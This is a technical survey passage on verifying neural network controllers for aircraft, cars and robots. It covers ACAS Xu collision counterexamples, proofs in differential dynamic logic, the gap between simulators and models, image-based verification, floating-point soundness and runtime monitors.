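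Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, quote one property that researchers have checked: if the other aircraft, known as the intruder, is directly ahead and moving towards the drone, the network commands a turn. Another common property, local robustness, requires the network to react correctly when a given input changes slightly. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, give an example of a property for VerticalCAS, a related system that advises climbs and descents. Throughout a certain region of states, the network should advise a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute.

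These properties cover only the situations their designers had in mind. A rule about an intruder directly ahead doesn't restrict the command when the intruder is behind. Each property also concerns a single decision. A 1.5-degree turn by a slow drone is harmless when the intruder is 10 miles away, so any reasonable property would allow it, but fifty of these turns in a row can put the drone in the intruder's path.

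### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove the closed loop safe over its whole operating range, which includes drone speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200, and all headings. Their assumptions favour the controller. The sensors are perfect, the drone follows each command exactly and at once, both aircraft hold a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Real conditions are harder, so a controller meant for them should at least be safe under these assumptions.

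To avoid bounding the network's output over sets of inputs, they altered the controller slightly. It rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network, so every state in a grid cell leads to the same command, and one run of the network is enough to find that command. The analysis then works backwards:

1. Divide all states with less than 500 feet between the aircraft into pieces. On a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, with separate pieces for each previous command and for level or changing relative altitude, there are 1,267,200.
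2. For each piece, calculate exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Run the network on the grid cells that cover those earlier states, and discard every cell in which it would have given a different command.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no path leads to this piece. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart in some of them, which is beyond the system's range, there is a path from a valid starting state to a collision.
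5. Replay that starting state with the original controller, which does no rounding. If the aircraft stay apart, refine the grid and search again.

The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that the original controller also produced.

In one of these runs, the drone flies at 114 feet per second (78 miles per hour) and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second (750 miles per hour). They start 61,462 feet apart. If the drone flew straight, the intruder would cross behind it and come no closer than about 4,260 feet. But after seven seconds the network commands a weak right turn, and every later command is also a right turn. The drone curves back into the intruder's path, and 61 seconds after the start the two are 254 feet apart. The intruder is never directly ahead of the drone, so the property about turning away from an intruder ahead never applies.

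Near the end of another run, which lasts 159 seconds, the command changes from weak left to strong right just as the intruder passes directly behind the drone, where the angle in the network's input jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump probably causes the near-collision. The two inputs describe almost the same situation but are far apart as numbers, so a robustness check that allows only small changes to the input would never compare them.

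Collisions like these are rare among random encounters. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters drawn evenly from the operating range, with both aircraft at the same altitude, and about one in 88,000 ended in a collision. This controller would pass a statistical verification with 459 trials more than 99 percent of the time. None of the simulated collisions involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390. Real traffic is not spread evenly over the operating range, so these figures don't show how often the system would fail in service.

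Bak and Tran obtained a proof for fast drones, flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for the controller that rounds its inputs. With the original controller, the aircraft can still collide at 964 feet per second. The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second, although Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time. This limitation doesn't affect the collisions they found, because the aircraft are too close at the moment of the check.

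### Narrower proofs and probabilities

Other closed-loop analyses have proved safety under narrower conditions. Bak and Tran describe an analysis of Horizontal CAS, a simpler relative of ACAS Xu, that fixed the drone's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, and took 227 hours of processor time. At those speeds, their own method proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute, again with rounding. They say earlier proofs for the full ACAS Xu networks, including the work of Clavière and colleagues, covered only particular scenarios with small sets of starting states. These proofs don't contradict the collisions, because each holds only for its own speeds and starting states.

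Katz and colleagues account for pilots' mistakes by computing an upper limit on the probability of a collision. A yes-or-no analysis that allows for every possible mistake will find a path to a collision for almost any controller, however unlikely that path is. In their model of VerticalCAS, the pilot responds a second late and, after an instruction to climb or descend, accelerates in the wrong direction 20 percent of the time. Five wrong responses in a row then have a probability of $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000, but a yes-or-no analysis would treat that sequence like any other.

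They divide the state space into cells and use a network verification tool to find the set $A_c$ of all advisories that the network could give somewhere in cell $c$. The limit for that cell is

$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_{c'} T(c' \mid c, a)\, P(c'),$$

where $T(c' \mid c, a)$ is the probability of moving to cell $c'$ after advisory $a$, and $P = 1$ for cells that contain a collision. The maximum assumes that the network gives the worst advisory possible anywhere in the cell. Where a movement could end in several cells, the calculation also assumes the most dangerous one. In this method the network-only result is one ingredient of a closed-loop calculation. The limit depends on the assumed behaviour of the pilots and intruders, and it would no longer hold if real pilots made more mistakes.

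### When a network-only proof is enough

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) derive the property the network must satisfy from a proof about the machine. Differential dynamic logic, the formal language for such proofs, has programs that combine ordinary instructions with differential equations, so a single program can describe both a controller and the machine's motion. The formula $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true after every possible run of the program $\alpha$. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proofs.

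This logic is badly suited to reasoning about the thousands of weights in a network, so Teuber and colleagues divide the work:

1. Write a control envelope, which is a rule for which commands are allowed in each state. It doesn't specify which of the allowed commands the controller will choose.
2. Prove in the logic that any controller that obeys the envelope keeps the machine safe for unlimited time. This requires an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every allowed command.
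3. Derive from the envelope a formula that tests whether a given command is allowed in a given state.
4. Use a network verification tool to search for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network gives a forbidden command. If there is no such state, the system with this network is safe for unlimited time.

For the cart that rolls toward a wall, suppose that the only unsafe event is touching the wall, so the invariant is $x > 0$. The network commands a speed $u(x)$ and issues a new command at least every $T$ seconds. Before the next command the cart can cover at most $T\,u(x)$ metres, so the envelope allows a speed only if

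$$x - T\,u(x) > 0.$$

If the network meets this condition at every $x > 0$, the cart is still short of the wall when the next command arrives and, by the same argument, at every later command. The network that computes $x/2$ meets the condition when commands are one second apart, since $x - x/2$ is positive, but fails it when they are three seconds apart, since $x - 3x/2$ is negative.

The method can also reveal failures that happen after the period a time-limited proof covers. Suppose that distances below 0.5 metres are unsafe, as in the original example. The proof that the cart stays safe for three seconds is correct, but a cart that starts at 8 metres is only 0.25 metres from the wall after five seconds. The condition for safety over unlimited time is now $x - T\,u(x) \ge 0.5$ for every $x \ge 0.5$, and the network violates it, for example, at 0.8 metres.

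The last step of the method examines only the network, but the plant equations determine which property that step checks. The guarantee therefore depends on those equations as much as a reachability proof does. The method also needs an envelope and an invariant, which may be hard to find for a complicated machine. If the envelope is stricter than necessary, a safe network can fail the check.

For realistic machines the condition is usually nonlinear. Braking distance, for example, grows with the square of speed. Most network verification tools accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues developed a method that breaks nonlinear conditions into pieces those tools can handle. They proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios of a vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, and in unsafe scenarios they listed every region with counterexamples. They report that approximation errors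 prevented closed-loop reachability tools from giving guarantees for unlimited time.

### A highway car that passed its tests

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applied the method to a simulated car on a highway. The task came from a challenge that supplied a written specification and a simulator, highway-env. The network has to follow another car in a single lane without hitting it, and can brake, hold its speed or accelerate.

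The specification lets the front car brake at any moment. Let $B$ be the hardest deceleration of the front car and $b$ the deceleration that the following car can always count on. If both cars brake now, they stop without touching as long as

$$x_e + \frac{v_e^2}{2b} + L < x_o + \frac{v_o^2}{2B},$$

where $x_e$ and $v_e$ are the position and speed of the following car, $x_o$ and $v_o$ are those of the front car, and $L$ is the length of a car. This is the core of the invariant. The envelope always allows braking. It allows the car to hold its speed only if there is room to drive on until the next decision and brake then, which adds $v_e T$ to the left side.

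Suppose both cars are 5 metres long, travel at 30 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the network decides once a second. The following car can then hold its speed only if the cars' positions are more than 35 metres apart. To accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, it needs more than 70 metres, because it would travel farther before braking and then have to brake from a higher speed.

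Prebet and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 256 neurons in the simulator's default traffic. They report in their slides that it had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. They then tried to verify it for two cars. After 3.6 hours, the verifier had returned 14,917 regions of states in which the network gives a forbidden command.

A forbidden command doesn't always lead to a crash, since the front car may never brake. Prebet and colleagues therefore started simulations from a representative state in each region. They found 538 crashes with the default front car, all of which the following car could have avoided by braking. When the front car made an emergency stop, they found 3,593 crashes.

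The network that had never crashed in default traffic crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs in which the front car made an emergency stop and the following car had only its guaranteed braking power. Each run began from a randomly drawn state that satisfied the invariant, so braking in time could always have prevented a crash.

Two modified versions of the controller checked every command against the envelope. The monitored version replaced a forbidden command with braking, while the shielded version chose whichever allowed command the network rated highest. The reward in the table is the simulator's score for driving performance.

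| | Network alone | Monitored | Shielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes, default front car | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average reward, default front car | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Crashes, braking front car | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Average reward, braking front car | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

Both versions prevented every crash in these tests, and shielding had no measurable drawback in default traffic. Prebet and colleagues say the crashes are provably avoided, but the proof doesn't strictly cover these runs because the simulator didn't always match the model. It occasionally produced speeds outside the specified range, so they had to widen the shield's limits. A stricter shield would have acted only when the traffic behaved as the model describes, but early experiments showed that it would then have been off in most states.

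### The gap between model and simulator

Prebet and colleagues call such differences the model-to-simulation gap. A network trained in a simulator learns to handle the simulator's conditions, so if these are milder than the ones in the proof's model, the network may fail verification however well it performs in training. They found several differences:

- **Commands.** In the controllers supplied with the challenge, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would therefore accelerate to 15 when the network told it to brake. Prebet and colleagues trained their own networks with direct control of acceleration to remove this difference.
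- **Other drivers.** The simulator controls the other cars with a formula designed for studying traffic jams, under which they hardly ever brake hard.
- **Braking power.** The car always had full braking power in training, but the specification allows for less.
- **Starting states.** The simulator seems to draw starting states from only a small part of the allowed range.
- **Time steps.** The simulator moves the cars in short jumps, whereas the model describes continuous motion.

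The time steps produced some crashes that should have been impossible. The proof shows that braking is always enough to avoid a crash, but in a later experiment, 181 of the crashes with the default front car and 40 of those with a braking front car still happened when the following car made an emergency stop. With finer time steps, the emergency stop prevented all of them, but the network's own driving still led to a crash in almost every case.

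Prebet and colleagues treated the written specification as correct and the simulator as wrong. They note that this isn't always the right choice, and a project without a clear specification may have no way to decide which to trust. They didn't compare the model or the simulator with a physical car, so the study can't show which is closer to real traffic.

### What did the failed proofs predict?

The failed proof for the network with 256 neurons per layer predicted crashes in conditions that were rare in training. A thousand runs in default traffic had not revealed them. But the counterexamples alone don't show how often a car would meet such conditions. When each region was simulated once, about 4 percent of the regions led to a crash with the default front car and 24 percent with the braking one.

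Prebet and colleagues then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in harsher traffic. Other cars had a 15 percent chance of starting an emergency stop at each decision, and 80 percent of the runs started from states where a crash was avoidable. This network had no crashes in 1,000 braking tests, so its failure rate in such tests is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. But verification failed again, in 11,059 regions. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes with the default front car and 8,713 with a braking one.

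Verification therefore gave the same verdict for a network that crashed in 99.6 percent of the braking tests and one that crashed in none. Ranking the two by the number of crashes found from counterexamples would even put the worse network first. These counts are not fairly comparable because the check on the smaller network covered up to five cars instead of two and assumed that the car always had full braking power. But an engineer could not have used either the verdict or the counts to predict which network would do better in the braking tests.

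The specification says that front cars can brake hard, so a tester who read it could have found the larger network's failures by simulating a few emergency stops, without any proof. The smaller network passed the same test 1,000 times, and only the search for counterexamples revealed its crashes.

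## What do camera images and computer arithmetic do to a proof?

Most of the proofs described so far assume that the network receives inputs like those in the model, and that the onboard computer evaluates the network exactly as the mathematics defines it. Reflected laser rays violated the first assumption for the racing car, but there was an equation for what each ray should measure. No equation turns an aircraft's position into a picture of the runway, with its shadows, skid marks and worn paint. The second assumption is almost always slightly false because computers round the numbers they calculate with.

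### A generated runway

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) dealt with the missing equation by replacing the camera with a second neural network. The aircraft is a Cessna 208B taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. Software shrinks each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The controller's network uses these pixels to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a fixed formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

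The stand-in for the camera is a generative adversarial network. A generator learns to produce pictures while a second network learns to tell them from true ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The training set was 10,000 pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading plus two latent variables, which are free numbers that account for whatever else changes the picture, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. The proof then takes four steps:

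1. Connect the generator's output to the controller's input, which gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128.
2. Divide the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells.
3. For each cell, bound the steering angle over every state in the cell and every allowed value of the latent variables.
4. Move the cell through the equations for the aircraft's motion, mark every cell it could reach, and repeat.

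Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if its heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which probably has no room left to turn. They also proved that an aircraft with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

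### Which images does the proof cover?

The proof covers the images the generator can produce, so Katz and colleagues measured how close these come to the true ones. For each training image, they used a verification tool to find the nearest image the generator can produce. Distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel has changed from black to white, or that all 128 pixels are off by about 9 percent of the black-to-white range.

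The nearest generated images look much like the true ones, and even the worst match differs only by a slight tilt in the runway's edge line. The measure also detected a bad generator, which could produce only the stretches of runway between the centreline dashes. In simulation, the controller's estimates were about equally noisy on true and generated images, and taxi runs from nine starting positions looked similar with both.

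However, the proof applies only to images the generator can produce exactly. With four inputs, the generator's images form at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space. A true image will almost never lie exactly on that surface, so the proof strictly covers almost no true images. It would extend to them if there were a limit on how much the steering can change between a true image and the nearest generated one, but the method includes no such limit. Katz and colleagues leave the obvious remedy, allowing for pixel noise around each generated image, to future work.

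In other places the set of images is too large. The generator produced artefacts near the limits of the latent variables, so the team narrowed the range of each variable from ±1 to ±0.8. That was reasonable, but the proof's coverage therefore depends partly on someone's judgement of which images look wrong.

Even the "true" pictures are simulator images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and the study also left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore does not cover a physical camera at dusk. The generator may differ from X-Plane, and X-Plane differs from the airport.

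### Tighter proofs about generated images

Later work has mostly improved the analysis of the generated images. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) found that the taxiing analysis has the same kind of false pairing that spoiled the interval proof for the cart. The taxiing analysis bounds the steering over a whole cell, then combines the extreme steering angles with the extreme headings, including pairs that never occur together. Cai and colleagues instead analyse the generator, the controller and the aircraft's motion as one unit, and join several control steps into one large network. The older method's final reachable set is 175 percent larger than theirs. They also analysed an emergency-braking system whose images have 24 times as many values. The older method could not prove any state of that system safe. But they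 state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, attribute much of the remaining slack to the latent variables. They removed these variables, so their camera model produces exactly one image for each state. With the same verification tool, the computed range of outcomes became 1.9 to 69 times narrower. Some of that gain comes from omitting real variation, since a physical camera in one position takes different pictures at noon and at sunset, and the model can't represent both. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that large changes in lighting may be a problem.

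Their experiments also cast doubt on pixel distance as a measure of a camera model's quality. They trained one version of the model only to reproduce the pixels, and another also to make the controller give the same command as it would for the true image. In a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, the two compare as follows:

| | Trained on pixels only | Trained on pixels and commands |
|---|---|---|
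| Mean squared pixel error | 0.0023 | 0.0029 |
| Average error in the command | 0.248 | 0.018 |
| Average deviation from the true path, as a share of the state range | 3.05% | 0.07% |

The version with slightly better images sent the car much farther off course. A controller's steering may depend heavily on a few pixels and not at all on most of the background, so the distances in the taxiing study are weak evidence about how the aircraft would steer.

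With the better version, the deviation averaged over 20 starting states was at most 0.8 percent in three simple tasks and 4.45 percent for a car braking in the driving simulator CARLA. But a safety margin has to cover the worst deviation, and Geng and colleagues leave a statistical limit on it to future work. The braking proof is also incomplete, with the verdict still unknown for 56 percent of the starting set after 800 seconds of computing.

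*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) revisits the taxiing and braking problems and calls braking the benchmark that "remains open". It tests its camera models on images held back from training, comparing the perception network's estimate of position or distance with the true value. This is a better test than pixel distance to the training images because it measures an error that reaches the controller and uses images the model wasn't fitted to.

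### Error bounds with a stated confidence

Verification is also possible without a camera model. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) trained small networks that receive the machine's state directly and imitate a controller that works from images. The small networks are easy to verify, but the image controller's path can stray from theirs. To find out how far, the team simulated 60 pairs of runs for each region of starting states and measured the largest gap between the two paths in each pair. By the same ranking argument that gave error limits for the racing car's state estimates, the largest gap in a new pair from the same region should, with 95 percent probability, be no larger than the 58th smallest of the 60. The team then enlarged the small network's reachable set by that limit.

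They compared the verdicts with simulated outcomes for tens of thousands of small cells of starting states. They counted a cell as safe if all ten random runs from it ended in the goal region. The last column below is calculated from their published rates.

| Task | Verified cells that were safe | Safe cells that were verified | Unverified cells that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 99.9% | 79% | about 10% |
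| Mountain car | 97.9% | 72% | about 18% |
| Cart-pole | 100% | 75% | about 13% |

Agreement and discrimination are both excellent here, but the verdicts discriminate between starting states for a single controller, which is easier than telling a safe controller from an unsafe one. The image controller's pictures came from the same simulator in the 60 calibration runs and the final test, so the comparison doesn't test anything like a change of lighting. According to the paper's theorem, the enlarged set contains the paths from every start in a region at once, but the ranking argument covers only one new start drawn at random from that region.

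The published error figures for these image controllers come from X-Plane, CARLA and the simple simulated tasks, so none of them bounds the error on photographs from a physical camera. Someone could get such a bound with the same ranking method by driving an instrumented aircraft along a runway many times, but it would apply only to runs under similar conditions.

### Why the order of addition matters

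Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, and round the result of each operation to fit. The order in which numbers are added can therefore change their sum. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

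The standard 64-bit format has 53 binary digits of precision, so the same thing happens at $2^{53}$, about 9 quadrillion. Above that point the format can store only even whole numbers. The value $2^{53}+1$ lies exactly halfway between two of them and rounds down to $2^{53}$. Szász (2025), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, works out what an interval analysis makes of this, if it carefully rounds its lower limit down and its upper limit up after every addition:

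| Order of addition | Computer's result | Computed interval |
|---|---|---|
| $(2^{53}+1)+1$ | $2^{53}$ | $2^{53}$ to $2^{53}+4$ |
| $2^{53}+(1+1)$ | $2^{53}+2$ | exactly $2^{53}+2$ |

Both intervals contain the exact sum, $2^{53}+2$, so both analyses are correct for exact arithmetic. But if the tool adds in the second row's order and the machine adds in the first row's, the machine's output lies outside the tool's interval.

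Each neuron adds up many weighted inputs, and the order of those additions depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, meaning correct bounds on the network as a mathematical function, from practical soundness, meaning correct bounds on what the deployed network outputs. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

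They also tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, on image classifiers built for the purpose. None was practically sound. Every configuration missed differences caused by the number of digits in use and at least one caused by the order of operations. Two of the verifiers belong to the CROWN family, as does one of the tools used in Cai and colleagues' braking analysis. Using more digits in the verifier doesn't help, because the result would still describe the ideal network instead of the deployed one. But if the computer running the network always adds in one known order, a verifier that follows the same order, precision and rounding rules gives bounds that hold for the deployed network.

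The study shows that a proof can fail in this way, but not how often ordinary trained networks behave differently enough to matter. It did not involve a controller or a machine.

### Proofs with room for error

Engineers can prove that the machine is safe even if each command is off by some amount, and then show that the rounding error is smaller than that, without reproducing every rounding step. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) does this with differential dynamic logic, the language of the unlimited-time proofs for the highway car. It treats safety as a game in which the controller picks a command and an opponent then shifts it by up to $\delta$. The opponent can shift the sensor readings in the same way. The proof succeeds if the controller's commands keep the machine safe whatever the opponent chooses.

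Some control rules fail this test however small $\delta$ is. Their example is a robot that can only roll toward a wall, much like the cart, and may choose any speed $v \ge 0$ that satisfies $x - Tv \ge 0$, where $x$ is its distance from the wall and $T$ the time between commands. Touching the wall is allowed but passing it is not. At $x = 0$ the only permitted speed is zero, and the slightest positive error causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't solve this, because a robot that can't reverse never regains the distance that small errors cost it. Once the robot can back away, the rule becomes

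$$x - T(v + \delta) \ge 0,$$

which at the wall requires it to reverse at a speed of at least $\delta$.

With this rule and one command per second, Teuber and colleagues proved that a simple formula standing in for a network stays safe with errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured distance and the speed. An ordinary 32-bit version of the formula has a rounding error of at most 0.00000537, about 47,000 times smaller than the proof allows. This margin let them cut the arithmetic to 17 bits or fewer and reduce the computing time from 68 processor cycles to 30.

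The method also works for real networks. A cruise controller with 256 neurons passed verification with errors of up to 1.0 in the commanded acceleration, and the check took 9.3 minutes instead of 2. Teuber and colleagues first had to repair the existing control rule, which was safe only if the car could brake at exactly its maximum rate.

Another cruise controller chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. When two options score almost equally, a tiny error can change the network's choice, so the proof has to show that the car stays safe wherever an error of up to 0.01 could do this. None of these controllers drove a physical vehicle.

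### Which problem matters more in practice?

Rounding has caused physical failures. In 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers. US government auditors traced the failure to a small error in the battery's timekeeping arithmetic that had grown over about 100 hours of operation. The battery ran conventional software, not a neural network. None of the studies of physical cars, robots and drones described so far found a failure caused by arithmetic, but none was designed to look for one. For the racing car, the evidence points to perception, since its verified controllers crashed far more often when the reflective surfaces were exposed.

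The sizes of the errors suggest the same ranking. If the robot's rounding error of 0.00000537 is in metres per second and always acts in the most harmful direction, the real and modelled trajectories in the earlier example, with $L = 0.5$ per second, would be at most about a third of a millimetre apart after 7 seconds. The safety margin in that example was 30 centimetres. A single reflected laser ray can be wrong by more than 4 metres. Arithmetic deserves more attention when a proof has almost no margin, when a controller chooses between a few very different commands, or when someone may have built a network to deceive the verifier.

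Rounding is also easier to deal with than camera images, because engineers can calculate a limit on the rounding error from the program before the machine runs. For camera images they can only collect samples, and those may not include the low sun or wet runway that the aircraft encounters later.

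## Can a running system tell whether its proof still applies?

Engineers cannot collect data in advance on every case of low sun, wet runway or fading battery, but a machine can check some of the assumptions behind its proof while it operates. The program that does this is called a runtime monitor. The proof shows that the machine is safe if the assumptions hold, so if the monitor confirms that they do, the conclusion applies to the current run.

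A monitor can check only what the machine can measure. The cart that rolls toward a wall can measure its distance from the wall, but not how slippery the next metre of floor is. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states more generally that engineers cannot turn every verified property into a runtime check.

### Giving each assumption a probability

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate the probability that a proof applies at a given moment. They first write the proof's assumptions as a logical formula. If a robot's proof needs an accurate motion model $D$ and at least one working distance sensor, $S_1$ or $S_2$, the formula is $D \land (S_1 \lor S_2)$, where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". The assumptions must be chosen so that the proof holds whenever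 the formula is true. To find such assumptions, they divide the starting states and the uncertain model parameters into small boxes, try to verify each box, and keep the boxes that they can verify.

They then build a monitor for each assumption, which uses sensor readings to estimate the probability that the assumption holds. A monitor is calibrated if its assumption holds in 80 percent of the cases where its estimate is 0.8, and likewise for every other estimate. If the assumption holds in only 60 percent of those cases, the monitor is overconfident, which is more dangerous than being underconfident.

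Raw monitor outputs are often badly calibrated. Ruchkin and colleagues correct them with a method called Platt scaling, which replaces an output $m$ with

$$m' = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(c \ln\frac{m}{1-m} + d\right)}.$$

They fit the constants $c$ and $d$ to recorded runs in which they know whether the assumption held. The values $c = -1$ and $d = 0$ leave the monitor's output unchanged, while changing $c$ to $-0.5$ lowers an output of 0.9 to 0.75. Calibration alone does not make a monitor useful. If an assumption holds 70 percent of the time, a monitor that always outputs 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but never gives a warning.

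The last step is to combine the probabilities. Suppose a proof needs two assumptions, and their monitors output 0.9 and 0.8. If the assumptions are independent, both hold with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Without independence, all that follows is

$$\max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 - 1) \;\le\; P(A_1 \land A_2) \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2),$$

which gives a range from 0.7 to 0.8. The probability is lowest if the two violations never coincide, and highest if the rarer violation occurs only together with the other. Independence matters more when the monitors are less confident. With outputs of 0.6 and 0.5 the product is 0.3, but the true probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

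Ruchkin and colleagues describe independence as a conservative simplification unless the assumptions share a cause of violations. But when both assumptions must hold, a shared cause makes the violations overlap, so the true probability is higher than the product of the individual probabilities and the estimate is still conservative. A shared cause makes the estimate too optimistic when the proof needs only one of the two assumptions to hold. If two sensors work with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, independence implies that at least one works with probability $1 - 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.98$. If fog disables both, that probability could be as low as 0.9.

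The team also tried a weighted average, which can hide a failing assumption. If the monitors output 1.0 and 0.2, an equally weighted average is 0.6, although the chance that both assumptions hold is at most 0.2. Two other methods, logistic regression and a Bayesian estimate, use recordings of both monitors together to learn how to combine their outputs.

### How well did the combined monitors predict failures?

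Ruchkin and colleagues ran two simulated case studies. In the first, a neural controller has to get an underpowered car up a hill within 110 steps, which requires backing up the opposite slope to gain speed. The proof assumes a suitable combination of starting position and sensor error, and the gentler of two possible hills. In the second, an underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. That proof assumes that the vehicle has a suitable position and heading and moves as the model describes. In about a third of the runs, a fin could get stuck, which limits how sharply the vehicle can turn and violates the assumption about its motion.

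Each system had two monitors. A state monitor estimated whether the proof covered the system's current state, and a consistency monitor tested whether the last few readings fitted the model's equations. The data came from 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the vehicle. The team randomly split the data in half 20 times, each time using one half for tuning and the other for testing.

The table shows how well each monitor separated cases that ended safely from those that did not. The score is the probability that the monitor assigned higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe case than to a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

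| | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Consistency monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Every combination performed better than either of its parts. The assumptions were well chosen, since after a violation the car succeeded only 18 percent of the time and the vehicle only 6 percent. As with the image controllers, though, these results only show that situations can be told apart for a single controller.

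The outputs were less reliable as probabilities. In both studies, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in its worst range of outputs. Penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration corrected this for the underwater vehicle but made almost no difference for the car. The car's consistency monitor became more cautious on average, but its outputs of 0.9 or more became less cautious. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors as an early warning, not as the final judgement on safety.

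Calibration also depends on how common violations are. Suppose a monitor is calibrated on data in which the assumption fails a third of the time, and it outputs a 50 percent chance that the assumption holds. Its readings are then twice as likely under a violation as without one. If the assumption fails only once in 1,000 dives in service, the same readings leave a 99.8 percent chance that it holds. The vehicle would abandon many good dives because fins stuck far more often in the simulator used to calibrate its monitor than they do in service.

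### Monitors derived from a proof

A monitor can also be a strict yes-or-no check that comes from the proof itself. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe how to generate one, with a water tank as their example. A controller chooses the net inflow $f$ at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds, and the level $x$ must never exceed the maximum $m$. They prove that the tank is safe under any controller that obeys

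$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m - x}{\varepsilon}.$$

If a 10-litre tank contains 9 litres and decisions are up to 2 seconds apart, the rule allows an inflow of at most 0.5 litres per second.

ModelPlex produces three checks for this tank. The controller monitor tests each command against the rule before it reaches the valves, and replaces a command of 0.6 with one proved safe. The model monitor compares consecutive readings. After $t$ seconds the new level should be $x + ft$, allowing for measurement error and small effects the model omits, and $t$ should not exceed $\varepsilon$. The prediction monitor tests whether a command would still be safe if the plant differed from the model by up to a stated amount. If the pipes might deliver 0.1 litres per second more than commanded, the highest safe command at 9 litres drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

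Checking whether the tank is overflowing would catch the problem too late, though it would be simpler. The model monitor alone has the same weakness. If the command is 0.5 and the pipes deliver 0.6, the next reading is 10.2 litres, so the monitor detects the faulty model only after the spill. The prediction monitor would have rejected that command two seconds earlier.

If the controller and model monitors pass at every step, everything observed so far is consistent with the verified model, and the safety proof applies to the run up to that point. If the prediction monitor also passes, the system will still be safe at the next check even if the model monitor fails then, so a fallback can take over in time. Both conclusions require the real plant to stay within the stated deviation from the model. Mitsch and Platzer note that no guarantee is possible for a system that may differ from its model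 without limit.

The checks come from differential dynamic logic, the language of the unlimited-time proofs for the highway car. A safety proof uses $[\alpha]\varphi$, which means that $\varphi$ is true after every run of the program $\alpha$, while a monitor needs $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi$, which means that $\varphi$ is true after at least one run. The monitor's formula is true if some run of the model leads from the previous readings to the current ones. Before deployment, a theorem prover reduces this formula to a few inequalities and proves that they imply it, so the machine only has to check whether its readings satisfy them. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that most of the proof is complete in advance, and the measurements supply the few steps that concern the real world.

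*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines that can measure only part of their state. It also identifies the violations a fallback can always repair, which are those with no lasting physical effect, such as a bad command discarded before it reaches the valves and water spills. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues extend the chain of proofs down to the program that the machine executes and evaluate the result on commodity robot hardware. The proofs do not establish that the model describes the physical surroundings, so the monitors check this during operation.

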